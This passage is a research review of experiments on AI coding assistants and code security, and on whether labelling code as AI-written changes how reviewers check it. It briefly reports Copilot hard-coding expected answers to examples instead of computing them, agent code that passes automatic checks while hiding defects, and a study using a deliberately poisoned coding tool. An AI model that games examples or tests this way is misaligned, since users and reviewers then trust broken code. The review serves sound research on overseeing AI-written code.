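Jost and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. They hired freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, to write part of a web application in Python, including user registration and login. One group used the free version of Google's Gemini, another used the paid version, and a third was told to use no AI. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security but didn't tell them the study was about AI. They gave each program one point for each of five common vulnerabilities it avoided.

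The researchers excluded 30 people who had used the wrong tools or none, which left 159, or 53 in each group. They scored only the 138 programs that worked. The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The overall difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.077), and neither was the difference between paid Gemini and no AI after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.065). More years of programming experience modestly predicted better security, but the paper's text and tables give different effect sizes.

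The results differed greatly between vulnerabilities. Without AI, 40% of the programs stored passwords insecurely, compared with 17% with free Gemini and 20% with paid Gemini. But 93% to 96% of the programs in every group were open to cross-site request forgery, an attack in which a malicious website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. Only four people reported doing anything to prevent it. Gemini seems to have helped with a well-known vulnerability but done almost nothing about one that few developers were considering.

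Participants also rated the security of their own programs, apparently on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.23 without AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with paid Gemini. The people with Gemini were slightly more confident, as in Perry's experiment, but their code was also slightly more secure. All three groups seem overconfident, since the average program had about three of the five vulnerabilities.

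The other large recent experiment tested how developers use security APIs, which are sets of ready-made functions for things like encrypted connections and logins. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional Java developers two tasks, one with Copilot running on GPT-4o and one without Copilot. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to let a program read a user's Gmail account through OAuth, a standard way of granting access without sharing a password. The researchers told participants that they would judge their code on both correctness and security.

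Copilot helped a great deal with the harder task, writing a login program. Twenty of 22 people with Copilot got it working, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and they took 23 minutes on average instead of 62. Copilot made almost no difference to security. No solution in either condition was fully secure. Nobody's connection code checked that the server's certificate belonged to the intended server, and nearly everyone used or allowed outdated encryption (18 of 22 with Copilot, 19 of 22 without).

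Mousavi and colleagues also asked developers whether they believed they had solved each task securely. On the connection task, 14 of 22 developers using Copilot agreed, compared with 17 of 22 working without it. The numbers were reversed on the login task, so the total was 31 of 44 in each condition. Developers called their own solution insecure in three cases with Copilot and eight without, which hints at Perry's pattern. However, Copilot had no statistically significant effect on these ratings, and some of the developers who called their login solution insecure may have had programs that didn't work.

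Seven of the 44 participants mentioned security when they wrote to Copilot, and five of those had copied words from the task description. Mousavi and colleagues later reopened 38 of the saved conversations and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. It corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated encryption but none of the problems in the login code. It did advise people to store passwords and access tokens more safely. The developers could therefore have fixed some of their mistakes by sending Copilot one more sentence, but they would have needed expertise to fix the rest.

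Smaller studies suggest something similar. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), most of the 14 participants said they didn't fully trust AI with security, yet none mentioned security in their first prompts, and only two noticed an unstated security problem without help. The experiment in *HiLDe* (2025) measured confidence and vulnerabilities, but it compared two AI assistants and apparently had no group without AI, so it can help with choosing between assistants but can't replicate Perry's comparison.

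| Study | Assistant | Participants | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | Codex | 47, mostly students | Separate groups; five short tasks analysed | Less secure on four tasks; higher self-rated security |
| Sandoval and colleagues | Earlier Codex model | 58 students | Separate groups; shopping list in C | Critical bugs at most 10% more frequent |
| Asare and colleagues | Copilot | 25 students and professionals | With or without Copilot; two C problems | Little difference on the easier problem; higher scores on the harder one |
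| Oh and colleagues | Deliberately poisoned tool | 30 professionals | Lab experiment | More insecure code with the poisoned tool |
| Jost and colleagues | Gemini, free or paid | 159 freelancers, 138 scored | Three groups; Python web application | No significant difference in security; similar self-ratings |
| Mousavi and colleagues | Copilot with GPT-4o | 44 professionals | Each person did one Java task with Copilot and one without | No solution fully secure; no significant effect on self-ratings |

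### Why the results differ

Better models can't fully explain the differences between these results. The Codex assistant in Perry's experiment was much weaker than Gemini or GPT-4o, and it often chose unsafe libraries. But Sandoval and colleagues found little harm with an even weaker model, and Mousavi's developers gained almost nothing in security with a much stronger one.

The task probably matters as much, because the assistant's effect depends on how its usual answer compares with what the person would have done without it. On Perry's C task, participants struggled to get the assistant to write C, since it often returned JavaScript or Go, and nobody copied its output directly, so it's not surprising that the assistant did no clear harm there. Sandoval's experiment was also entirely in C. In Jost's experiment, Gemini's usual answer on passwords was presumably better than what many freelancers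 would have written.

Chance is another possible explanation for the difference, given Perry's 14 controls, but it would seldom produce a gap this large. The odds ratio for the assistant was 0.53 in Perry's experiment and 1.31 for free Gemini in Jost's, which is a gap of about 2.3 standard errors on the logarithmic scale that the regressions use. The comparison is rough because Jost and colleagues counted vulnerabilities in one program, whereas Perry and colleagues graded separate answers. Perry's regression table also doesn't show any allowance for one person contributing several answers. Without that allowance, the estimate would look more precise than it is.

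Participants' backgrounds also differed, since Perry and Sandoval relied mainly on students. Jost and colleagues found that experienced programmers wrote somewhat safer code, but they found no such benefit from security experience. Among participants using paid Gemini, those with no security experience scored higher (2.68) than those with some (2.00), though both subgroups were small. Several experienced participants said they trusted Gemini because they could check its output. One participant instead trusted it because of not knowing enough about security to tell whether the code was unsafe.

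Whether participants knew that security mattered explains less than one might expect. Perry and colleagues called the tasks security-related, Jost and colleagues asked for attention to security, and Mousavi and colleagues said they would evaluate it, so all three prompted people to some extent. The prompt evidently didn't lead Mousavi's participants to ask Copilot for secure code. People may get no such reminder at work, so both groups might do worse there than in the experiments. It's hard to say whether the gap between the groups would grow or shrink.

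### When "no significant difference" means little

A non-significant result means that the data don't rule out a difference of zero. It doesn't show that the groups were equal, because a small or noisy experiment will often miss a real difference. To show equivalence, researchers have to decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, then show that the whole range of plausible differences lies within that margin. Neither Jost nor Mousavi did this. Sandoval's claim comes closer, since it puts an upper limit on the extra bugs.

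By a rough calculation from Jost's published averages and standard deviations, free Gemini raised the score by 0.26 points (95% interval about −0.15 to 0.67) and paid Gemini raised it by 0.45 (about −0.01 to 0.91). If the smallest difference worth caring about is half a point, or half a vulnerability per program, the experiment doesn't show equivalence, because both intervals extend above 0.5. Both intervals do lie well above −0.5, which is decent evidence that Gemini didn't make these programs much less secure. Jost and colleagues also suggest that developers may not need the paid version if the free one offers comparable security, but their data don't show that the two are comparable either.

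Even the evidence against a large harm may be biased, because Jost and colleagues scored only working programs. This excluded six people who worked without AI, 12 who used free Gemini and three who used paid Gemini. If the people who failed to produce a working program would also have written the least secure code, the free Gemini group looks better than it should. Random assignment doesn't prevent this bias, because the exclusions happened after the groups were formed.

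Mousavi's experiment is even weaker evidence that code written with and without Copilot is equally secure. Every solution in both conditions had at least one flaw, so the share of secure solutions can't reveal a difference in either direction. The rates for single mistakes are imprecise. For example, outdated encryption appeared in 18 of 22 cases with Copilot and 19 of 22 without it, which is compatible with anything from about 26 percentage points fewer mistakes with Copilot to 17 points more. The experiment does show that professionals who know someone will check the security of their code can still miss several standard protections, with or without AI.

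### Why this is not evidence about reviewers

The participants in all of these experiments were writing code. They decided what to ask for, adopted some suggestions, changed others and submitted the result as their own work. Nobody reviewed a finished change by someone else. Reading a suggestion before accepting it is something like a small review, so the experiments have some relevance. But they can't show that people check AI code less carefully than human code, because no group received suggestions from a human.

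Programmers who use an assistant can produce less secure code even if they check it just as carefully. Suppose a programmer catches 40% of flaws, whoever introduced them. If she writes the code herself and introduces a flaw in 20% of programs, 12% of her finished programs will be flawed. If an assistant writes it and introduces a flaw in 50% of programs, 30% will be flawed. Perry and colleagues compared finished programs, so their result could come from more flaws in the code before checking, from weaker checking, or from both.

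Using code written by people can also lead developers to write less secure code. Jost and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which Android developers who used Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, wrote less secure code than those who used official documentation or books. These developers weren't relying on an AI, but they had a convenient source of working code, some of it insecure. Having such a source, rather than over-trusting an AI, may explain much of the insecure code that Perry's participants wrote.

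Perry's confidence ratings come closer to automation bias, since people with the assistant rated their code more highly even though it was often worse. But they were rating their own finished work. The belief that AI writes good code (a label effect), the polish of the output (a fluency effect) or getting an answer quickly could each have raised the ratings. Isolating the label effect takes a different kind of experiment, in which people see the same code under different author names.

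These assistants also differ from current ones in how much they do on their own. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, distinguish six levels of autonomy, from suggesting the next few words to planning and starting work without being asked. The experiments described here are near the bottom of that range, where a person decides on each piece of code. At level 4, where autocomplete is level 0, an agent writes and tests a whole change and a person approves only the outcome, such as a pull request. That approval is much closer to ordinary code review than anything Perry's participants did.

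Later papers nevertheless cite Perry's experiment in arguments about review. Jha and colleagues do so in their survey, in a passage on overtrust and automation bias. Citing another source, they argue that developers accept AI suggestions with less scrutiny than they would give a human colleague's code. They then present Perry's finding as part of the evidence and conclude that faster coding doesn't necessarily bring more effective review. That may well be right, but Perry and colleagues studied neither review nor code by human colleagues. Jha and colleagues also call the participants developers, although most were undergraduates. In an earlier passage on insecure code, they cite the experiment for what it measured, alongside a study of C code that found a smaller effect.

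*Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a synthesis of research on AI-written code, stays closer to the experiment. It reports that participants often wrote less secure code and were more overconfident, and it advises giving the assistant more context and not trusting its output too much. But it leaves out the 14 controls, the p-value of 0.056 and the age of the model, so a reader who sees only this summary could easily take the finding for a settled fact about programmers and AI.

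## Experiments that change only the stated author

Researchers can test whether people check code differently when they think an AI wrote it by showing everyone the same code and changing only the stated author. They randomly tell each reviewer that either a person or an AI wrote it. Because the code is identical, any systematic difference between the two groups is a label effect. The experiments on writing code couldn't isolate this effect, because participants with and without an assistant ended up with different programs.

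At least seven experiments since 2020 have used this design or something close to it. None found that reviewers, on average, checked code less carefully because they thought an AI had written it. Some found no difference, and others found that reviewers put in more effort or were more suspicious. This is decent evidence that labeling code as AI-written does not cause a large increase in over-trust, but only two of the seven clearly measured whether people dealt correctly with faulty code.

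In a between-subjects experiment, each person sees only one kind of label, so the experiment needs many people to average out differences in skill. In a within-subjects experiment, each person sees both kinds and serves as their own comparison, but may guess the purpose of the study and try to look fair. Some experiments compare an AI label with a human one. Others compare it with no label, which works only if people assume that a human wrote the unlabelled code.

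### Early experiments

Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, studied 37 students who reviewed code changes attributed to men, women or machines. The students accepted changes labelled as machine-written less often than changes labelled as human-written. They also acknowledged a bias against machines that was about three times as large as their gender bias. But the lower acceptance rate may only reflect a stricter standard for accepting machine-labelled changes, not better detection of faults.

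In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) tracked people's eyes as they reviewed patches (small fixes to a program). Automatic repair tools had produced all the patches, but the researchers labelled some of them as human work. When a patch had a machine label, reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests. Eye movements alone can't show whether this was a sensible way to check a machine's work or a shortcut to avoid reading it. Participants were also more comfortable giving a critical task to a repair tool, so even in 2020 they weren't simply suspicious of the tools.

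The two experiments above predate AI coding assistants. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used real output from an early version of GitHub Copilot. The researchers wrote prompts that they knew would lead Copilot to make typical mistakes, and collected three small Java programs with 12 bugs in total. One bug, in a zoo program, was that the code for a lion set the colour of its feathers. The 28 participants, mostly students, had 20 minutes per program to check and repair the code, and they could use Copilot. The researchers told 14 of them that Copilot had written the code and told the other 14 nothing about its origin.

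The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs (about 97 of 168 attempts) and the uninformed group fixed 44.6% (about 75 of 168), with a p-value of 0.042. The informed group did better on eight bugs, worse on one and equally well on three. If the test treated each person as one observation, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about half a percentage point to 26 points, so the benefit could be large or nearly nothing.

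Informed participants also reported more effort (6.4 against 5.6 on a standard workload questionnaire), and their eyes rested on the screen for longer (254 seconds per task against 207). They used search and navigation tools more often, though that difference had a p-value of 0.078, which Tang and colleagues call "partially" significant. The researchers ran many such tests on 28 people, so some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance.

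The informed group may have fixed more bugs because they had more help from Copilot, rather than because the label made them more vigilant. They used Copilot about twice as often during the repairs (11.2 times per task against 6.1, p = 0.093). It is also unclear where their extra attention went. Tang and colleagues conclude that informed participants concentrated on the prompts, but in the paper's figures that group has a higher ratio of time on code to time on comments.

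The interviews suggest another way the label might have helped. In one program, Copilot had hard-coded the expected answers to the examples instead of computing them. Several participants were confused and looked for a special meaning in the numbers. People generally assume that a programmer had a reason for writing something odd, but knowing that an AI wrote it may let them treat it as a mistake.

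### Whether reviewers accept wrong changes

*The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of the label effect. The researchers studied code revisions, which are small changes that someone proposes in response to a reviewer's comment. On platforms such as GitHub, a reviewer can accept a revision with one click. The researchers suspected that this convenience leads people to accept revisions without working through them, especially when the code is hard.

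Singh and colleagues asked 385 participants to review a set of changes that included one revision labeled as written by either a human or an AI. Each participant saw code of either low or high complexity. The researchers counted accepting an incorrect revision as over-compliance and rejecting a correct one as under-compliance. This makes the experiment much more informative about missed errors than a comparison of overall acceptance rates, because accepting more revisions is good when they are correct.

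The label had no statistically supported effect on any of these outcomes, and there was no supported evidence that it changed the effect of complexity. Reviewers accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex.

The complexity result matters for AI code even though the label made no difference. Reviewers who can't fully understand a complex change may accept it as proposed. If AI systems tend to produce more complicated code than people do, reviewers will accept more mistakes in AI code even if they trust AI no more than they trust colleagues. In a company's records, this would be hard to distinguish from over-trust. It also isn't quite a workload effect, since the amount of code may be the same and only the difficulty of each item differs.

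Reviewers who accept more wrong revisions could be worse at telling wrong revisions from correct ones (lower sensitivity) or readier to accept revisions in general (a more lenient criterion). Simplifying the code would help reviewers who can't see the flaws, while lenient reviewers might only need a reason to be stricter.

The null result for the label is less conclusive than one would expect from a sample of 385, because participants can over-comply only when a revision is wrong. If half of them saw an incorrect revision, split evenly between the two labels, each label would have about 96 people. If around half of those people accepted the revision, the 95% interval for the difference between the labels would extend about 14 percentage points either way, and the experiment would detect a true difference of ten points only about 30% of the time. The result is therefore evidence against a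 very large label effect on accepting errors, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one.

### How long reviewers look

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) measured attention instead of decisions. The participants were 32 practitioners from 20 organisations in Europe, averaging seven years in industry. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, presented as pull requests, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all the code. The researchers took it from pre-October 2021 versions of two popular open-source projects, which predate ChatGPT and the general use of Copilot.

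The researchers told participants to imagine working at a company where programmers may use an internal chatbot, CodeForgeAI, if they label the code it writes. They invented the chatbot so that experience with a real product wouldn't influence anyone. In two of the four files, a highlighted block with a header marked one or two segments as the chatbot's work. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a given segment with a label and others saw it without one.

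An eye tracker recorded fixations, when the eye rests on one spot for more than 200 milliseconds, and saccades, the quick jumps between them. Total fixation time measures how long someone spent on a segment. Khojah and colleagues measured thoroughness by the length of the jumps, reasoning that people who skim make longer jumps than people who read closely.

Participants spent roughly 39% longer on labelled code, with a plausible range from 9% to 75%. The estimated effect was 0.33 on the logarithmic scale of the statistical model, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.56. The effect varied greatly between segments and almost disappeared for very short or simple ones. The label added about five seconds (33%) on a six-line segment and about 15 seconds (60%) on one of 25 lines. The length of the jumps hardly changed (0.01, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.10).

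Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on labelled code but didn't review it more thoroughly. This conclusion depends heavily on using the length of eye jumps to measure thoroughness. Jump length indicates how finely someone scans the page, which isn't the same as how well they understand it. A reviewer could read two lines, stop for ten seconds to think about an edge case, and go on reading with jumps of the same length as before. The researchers also cite earlier work in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs, so the extra time may have been useful.

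The experiment shows where reviewers spent their time, but not whether the label helped or hurt them. The researchers could have checked this, because they had planted faults in all four files. But they told participants that they wouldn't assess their performance, and they didn't score whether anyone found the faults.

Besides naming the author, the label included the date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used the prompt in their review. Five treated it as a requirement and went back and forth to check the code against it. Seven used it as documentation, typically reading it first to learn what the code was for, and two did both. Checking code against a prompt takes time even for someone with no opinion about AI, so some of the extra time may have come from the prompt or the highlighting.

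A prompt could help reviewers by giving them something independent to check against, but it could also mislead them. The models in Amster's experiment judged a formal statement slightly less well when they had seen the English requirement first, and reviewers who begin with a prompt may similarly see what they expect. Reading the prompt as a requirement seems safer than reading it as documentation, but Khojah and colleagues didn't measure which group found more faults.

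In the interviews, 20 of the 32 participants said the label hadn't changed how they reviewed, while 12 said they had looked for different things. Participants who trusted AI more expected fewer logic errors and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. A game developer said that strangely complex code from a person probably has a reason behind it, whereas from an AI it simply looks strange. Tang's participants had hinted at much the same reasoning.

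### How reviewers rate the author

An AI label might also change what reviewers think of the person who submitted the code. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, tested this with 447 software engineers at Microsoft. In October and November 2025, each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, for a total of 1,788 reviews.

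Each piece of code had a fictional author, either a Level 1 engineer (the most junior grade) or a Principal engineer. The message describing the change ended with a sentence stating either that AI had assisted with the code or that no AI was used. Each participant saw every combination of seniority and AI use once, in random order. Afterwards they rated the code's quality, readability and security, and the author's competence and laziness. They could also comment on individual lines.

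The AI sentence had no detectable effect on any outcome. Its estimated effect on the combined measure of the author's competence was −0.034 standard deviations (95% interval −0.130 to 0.061). Reviewers rated the same code lower for quality, readability and security when it was attributed to a junior engineer. A senior title raised the competence score by 0.178 and the combined code score by 0.148. Reviewers' own seniority didn't significantly change the effect of the title, so senior reviewers weren't just favouring their peers. The title had no effect on how many comments reviewers left.

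The seniority result helps in interpreting the AI result because it indicates that participants noticed the author information and that the ratings were sensitive enough to pick up a modest bias. However, the author's title stayed on screen in a header, next to a name and a photo, whereas the AI disclosure was one sentence in a message. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a prominent label can bias reviewers than that an inconspicuous one can't.

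Butler and colleagues were responding partly to an experiment that found the opposite. Gai, Hou and Tu (2025) studied code review at a large Chinese technology company in *Competence penalty is a barrier to the adoption of new technology*. As Butler and colleagues describe it, engineers who had used AI got competence ratings 9% lower (0.31 standard deviations). The penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves, at 0.46 standard deviations compared with 0.02 among adopters.

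These two results are fairly consistent. At the Chinese company, 41% of engineers had adopted AI, and weighting the two groups accordingly gives an average penalty of 0.28, close to the reported 0.31. At Microsoft, 97.8% of participants used AI to generate code at least occasionally. If reviewers there behaved like Gai's two groups, the average penalty would be about 0.03, well inside Butler's interval. But this doesn't show that using AI removes the bias, because early adopters probably thought better of the tool to begin with, and later adopters may keep their doubts.

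Both experiments are mostly about fairness to authors. A reviewer's opinion of a colleague who uses AI doesn't determine whether the reviewer catches a bug. Butler and colleagues used code with known bugs in three of their four samples but didn't measure whether reviewers found them. They counted comments without checking what the comments were about. Some participants left none even on code with planted bugs, so the researchers later required at least one. Rereading the comments on those three samples could show whether the sentence about AI changed how many bugs reviewers pointed out.

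| Study | Participants | Comparison | Main result | Bearing on missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 37 students | Human or machine author | Fewer machine-labelled changes accepted | Indirect: acceptance |
| Bertram and colleagues | Code reviewers | Human or machine label on patches from repair tools | Gaze moved from code to tests under the machine label | Indirect: gaze |
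| Tang and colleagues | 28, mostly students | Told or not told that Copilot wrote the code | 57.7% of bugs fixed when told, 44.6% when not | Direct, but Copilot also helped with repairs |
| Singh and colleagues | 385 developers | Human or AI label, at low or high complexity | No supported label effect; more wrong revisions accepted at high complexity | Direct: wrong revisions accepted |
| Khojah and colleagues | 32 practitioners | AI label with prompt, or no label | Longer fixation; same length of eye jumps | Indirect: faults planted but not scored |
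| Butler and colleagues | 447 Microsoft engineers | Human author who did or didn't use AI | No detected AI effect; lower ratings for junior authors | Indirect: ratings and number of comments |
| Gai and colleagues | Engineers at a Chinese technology company | Human author who did or didn't use AI | Lower competence ratings, mainly from non-adopters | Indirect: ratings |

### How much the null results rule out

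The interval in Butler's experiment excludes an AI penalty as large as the one at Gai's company, which Butler and colleagues convert to about −0.28 on their scale. It also excludes one as large as their own junior penalty. The upper end of the interval matters more for automation bias, because over-trust would raise the ratings of AI-assisted code. On the three samples with planted bugs, the AI sentence changed the combined code score by 0.019 (p = 0.734). That implies an interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.13, so the sentence didn't make reviewers rate faulty code much more highly.

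All of this assumes that reviewers noticed the sentence, but the researchers didn't ask them whether they had. They searched the optional written feedback instead and found that 28 of 238 reviews of AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 reviews of the other code. So at least some reviewers noticed the sentence. The rest may have missed it, or noticed it without writing about it.

A label can't influence someone who hasn't read it, so inattention shrinks the average effect. If half of the reviewers noticed the sentence, the effect on them would be about twice the average, and the interval would be about twice as wide. Butler's data therefore exclude a penalty of Gai's size only if at least 46% of reviewers noticed. That seems likely, because the message was short and the AI sentence took up much of it, but it's an assumption. The same caveat applies to any experiment that finds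 no label effect.

Tang's experiment has the opposite problem, since the uninformed participants might have guessed that an AI wrote the code. However, 11 of the 14 said afterwards that they hadn't realised it, although they had just had a tutorial on Copilot and could use it throughout. This suggests that people often assume a human author by default, which supports using unlabelled code as a control, at least for 2024 and earlier. Programmers who now see AI code every day may no longer make that assumption.

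An average effect of zero can also hide opposite effects in different people. Khojah's interviews suggest that reviewers who trust AI and reviewers who don't look for different errors. If the label makes the first group miss more logical faults and the second group miss fewer, an experiment that combines them may find no average effect. Gai's overall penalty hid a difference between groups, with a large penalty among non-adopters and almost none among adopters. To test for opposite effects, researchers would have to measure reviewers' trust beforehand and recruit enough people to compare the groups.

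### "AI wrote it" and "a person used AI"

The labels also differ in how much they attribute to the machine. Huang's students saw labels that named machines as the authors, with no person responsible for the patch. Butler's participants saw a named colleague who had used AI to help. In Khojah's experiment, a human colleague submitted the pull request and marked a few lines as the chatbot's. Reviewers might think differently about these cases, because a colleague who submits AI code has presumably looked at it and will have to answer for it.

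Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, ran 13 experiments outside programming, on tasks ranging from analytics to creative writing. They found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, even if they had used it only for proofreading. As Butler and colleagues summarise the argument, people trust such a person less than an AI agent that does the same task alone, because joint work makes it unclear who is responsible. Butler and colleagues found no such loss of trust at Microsoft, but they had no condition with an autonomous agent, so they couldn't compare trust in a person using AI with trust in an agent working alone.

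None of the recent experiments labelled a whole pull request as the work of an agent acting alone, the case that matters most as agents take over complete tasks. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on trust and evidence in the review of AI-authored pull requests, notes that Singh and colleagues studied decisions on individual revisions and Tang and colleagues studied repair, so neither studied the criteria for approving a pull request. Khojah's labelled segments were only two to 25 lines long. Approving a 900-line change from an agent also depends on considerations beyond whether each line looks right, such as whether the change was needed and whether anyone understands it.

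Wording may matter too, because reviewers could react differently to a co-author than to a tool. Butler and colleagues wrote their sentence before coding tools settled on a standard line that lists the AI as a co-author of the change.

### Whether any reviewers became less vigilant

The closest evidence of lower vigilance in these experiments concerns what people looked for. One of Khojah's participants, a software test manager, trusted AI code more than human code because they expected fewer logical errors in it, and reported paying it little attention unless they had time to spare. The eye tracker still recorded more time on the labelled segments. If this person spent the extra time on style, they could still have missed a logical fault, but there are no scores for the planted faults to check this.

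Several other findings suggest that people are more cautious when told that AI is the author. Acceptance was lower in Huang's experiment, repair was better in Tang's, and reading took longer in Khojah's. Survey responses are consistent with this. Reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) said they were less willing to accept AI changes without further explanation, even after automated checks had passed. However, Singh's results give reason to doubt that such caution always affects decisions.

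These results also don't rule out automation bias, because an experiment with an unfamiliar or one-off label can't detect habits that reviewers form over hundreds of uneventful approvals. In the cockpit experiments, complacency developed as people watched a machine that behaved steadily. Khojah's participants had never encountered CodeForgeAI, and a session of an hour or so gives people little chance to learn that a label usually precedes good code. Butler's engineers had long experience with AI and didn't rate AI-assisted code more highly, but they were reviewing four short samples for researchers, without a queue of other work.

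So the label alone probably isn't a strong cause of missed errors among attentive reviewers. If people do miss more errors in AI code, it's more likely because the code is complex, plausible or plentiful, though they may also have learned to trust a particular tool.

### Labels as a remedy

If telling people that an AI wrote the code makes them more careful, teams could label AI code. Tang and colleagues recommend this, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running coding agents, makes a fuller case for it. AI code has no stable visual signature, so reviewers can't reliably detect it. A provenance label records how the code was produced, so reviewers don't have to guess if the label appears where they review the code. The guide also notes that a label doesn't check the code or show that it is faulty.

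The guide bases its case for disclosure mainly on Tang's experiment, which is weak evidence for a remedy because, as the guide acknowledges, it used short pieces of code in a laboratory. The bugs also came from an early Copilot, and participants called some of them "ridiculous", such as the lion's feathers. A warning that the author may lack common sense is useful against mistakes like that, but probably less useful against a subtle error in otherwise competent code. The participants were also repairing code that they knew might be wrong, whereas an ordinary reviewer has to decide whether anything needs repair. Singh's larger experiment, which is closer to that decision, found no supported benefit from an AI label.

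Labels also have drawbacks. Informed participants in Tang's experiment reported more effort, and Khojah's reviewers spent more time on labelled code but were not shown to find more faults. If Gai's results hold elsewhere, disclosing AI use lowers a programmer's standing with colleagues who don't use AI, which gives programmers a reason not to disclose it. Gai and colleagues warn that compulsory disclosure could harm groups who already face prejudice. Citing their junior penalty, Butler and colleagues ask more broadly which facts about an author a review tool should display at all.

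An AI label also becomes less informative as AI use spreads. A reviewer can slow down for labeled changes when one in ten has the label, but not when nearly all of them do. She would then need more specific information to decide where to focus, such as whether a person had read the code before submitting it or which parts the tests don't cover.

Khojah and colleagues suggest attaching the prompt so that reviewers can compare the code with what the programmer asked for. They would store it separately and show it on request, because comments full of old prompts would clutter the program. According to the guide, the label also has to be preserved when a team merges code, or the history will look complete when it isn't. Even a label that doesn't make reviewers more vigilant could later help a team reconstruct how a fault got in.

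Singh and colleagues propose that review tools should draw attention to complexity instead, and support slower decisions on complex changes. Their experiment supports this better than it supports author labels, since complexity led people to accept wrong revisions. But they didn't test a warning about complexity, and Skitka's cockpit participants did no better with the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Simplifying the change itself, for example by asking the agent to split it up, seems more promising, as long as there aren't so many pieces that reviewers start to skim them. Teams could test either idea as the guide recommends for labels, by comparing similar changes with and without it in their own tools and under their usual review queue.

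## Experiments with faulty AI code, passing tests and AI-written reviews

When AI code reaches a reviewer, it usually looks tidy, has often passed some automated tests, and may come with an explanation or a review by another AI. Experiments that change only the stated author leave these things out. Other experiments include them by giving people real or simulated AI output, some of it faulty, and counting the faults they miss.

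People missed many faults in these experiments, and usually felt confident when they did. There is also some evidence that a passing test or a ready-made list of problems affects what reviewers look at. But only one of the experiments compared AI code with code written by people, so we can't tell from them whether the same reviewers would do better with a colleague's work.

### When the automatic checks pass

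Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Most participants rated their Python as intermediate. In each task they asked the agent for a function, and could then edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and run a set of hidden automatic checks. They had to get a passing result before handing in the function. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

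The agent's first version was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it had an obvious fault that made the checks fail, and a comment pointed it out. In the remaining two it had a subtle fault, which the researchers call a silent defect, but passed the checks. Participants did the tasks in two rounds of three, with one task of each kind per round. After the first round, they saw how their solutions had performed.

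Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with results. The rate varied widely between tasks, but participants' confidence did not.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Build attendance lists | Drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
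| Build a waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total members' charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The fault that almost everyone missed was a "less than or equal to" sign that should have been a "less than" sign, which merged a class ending at ten with another starting at ten. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a little more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't.

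In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks. In 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. They misread the evidence in five of these 35 cases, recognised the defect but failed to fix it in four, and fixed it in 26. In two other cases, participants found and fixed the defect without a targeted test.

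The task about charges shows why generic checking fails. A test with an ordinary charge or a cancelled charge passes. The defect appears only when a test combines a charge with an equal refund and the total isn't zero. Many participants checked the code instead of simply accepting it, but in ways that couldn't have revealed the defect.

Some people also had the agent do the checking, for example by asking it to write the tests. *Looks Fine to Me* doesn't treat this as wrong in itself, provided the person understands what the tests cover. *How Students Use Generative AI for Software Testing* (2025), an observational study, suggests that people may not look closely at such tests. Several students felt less accountable for tests ChatGPT had written and were more inclined to accept them uncritically.

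Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect, so this doesn't prove that slower reviewers catch more. Skill seems to have mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

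Catching a visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This fits the cockpit finding that people monitor a machine better when its quality keeps changing. But the group with a correct task in between had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

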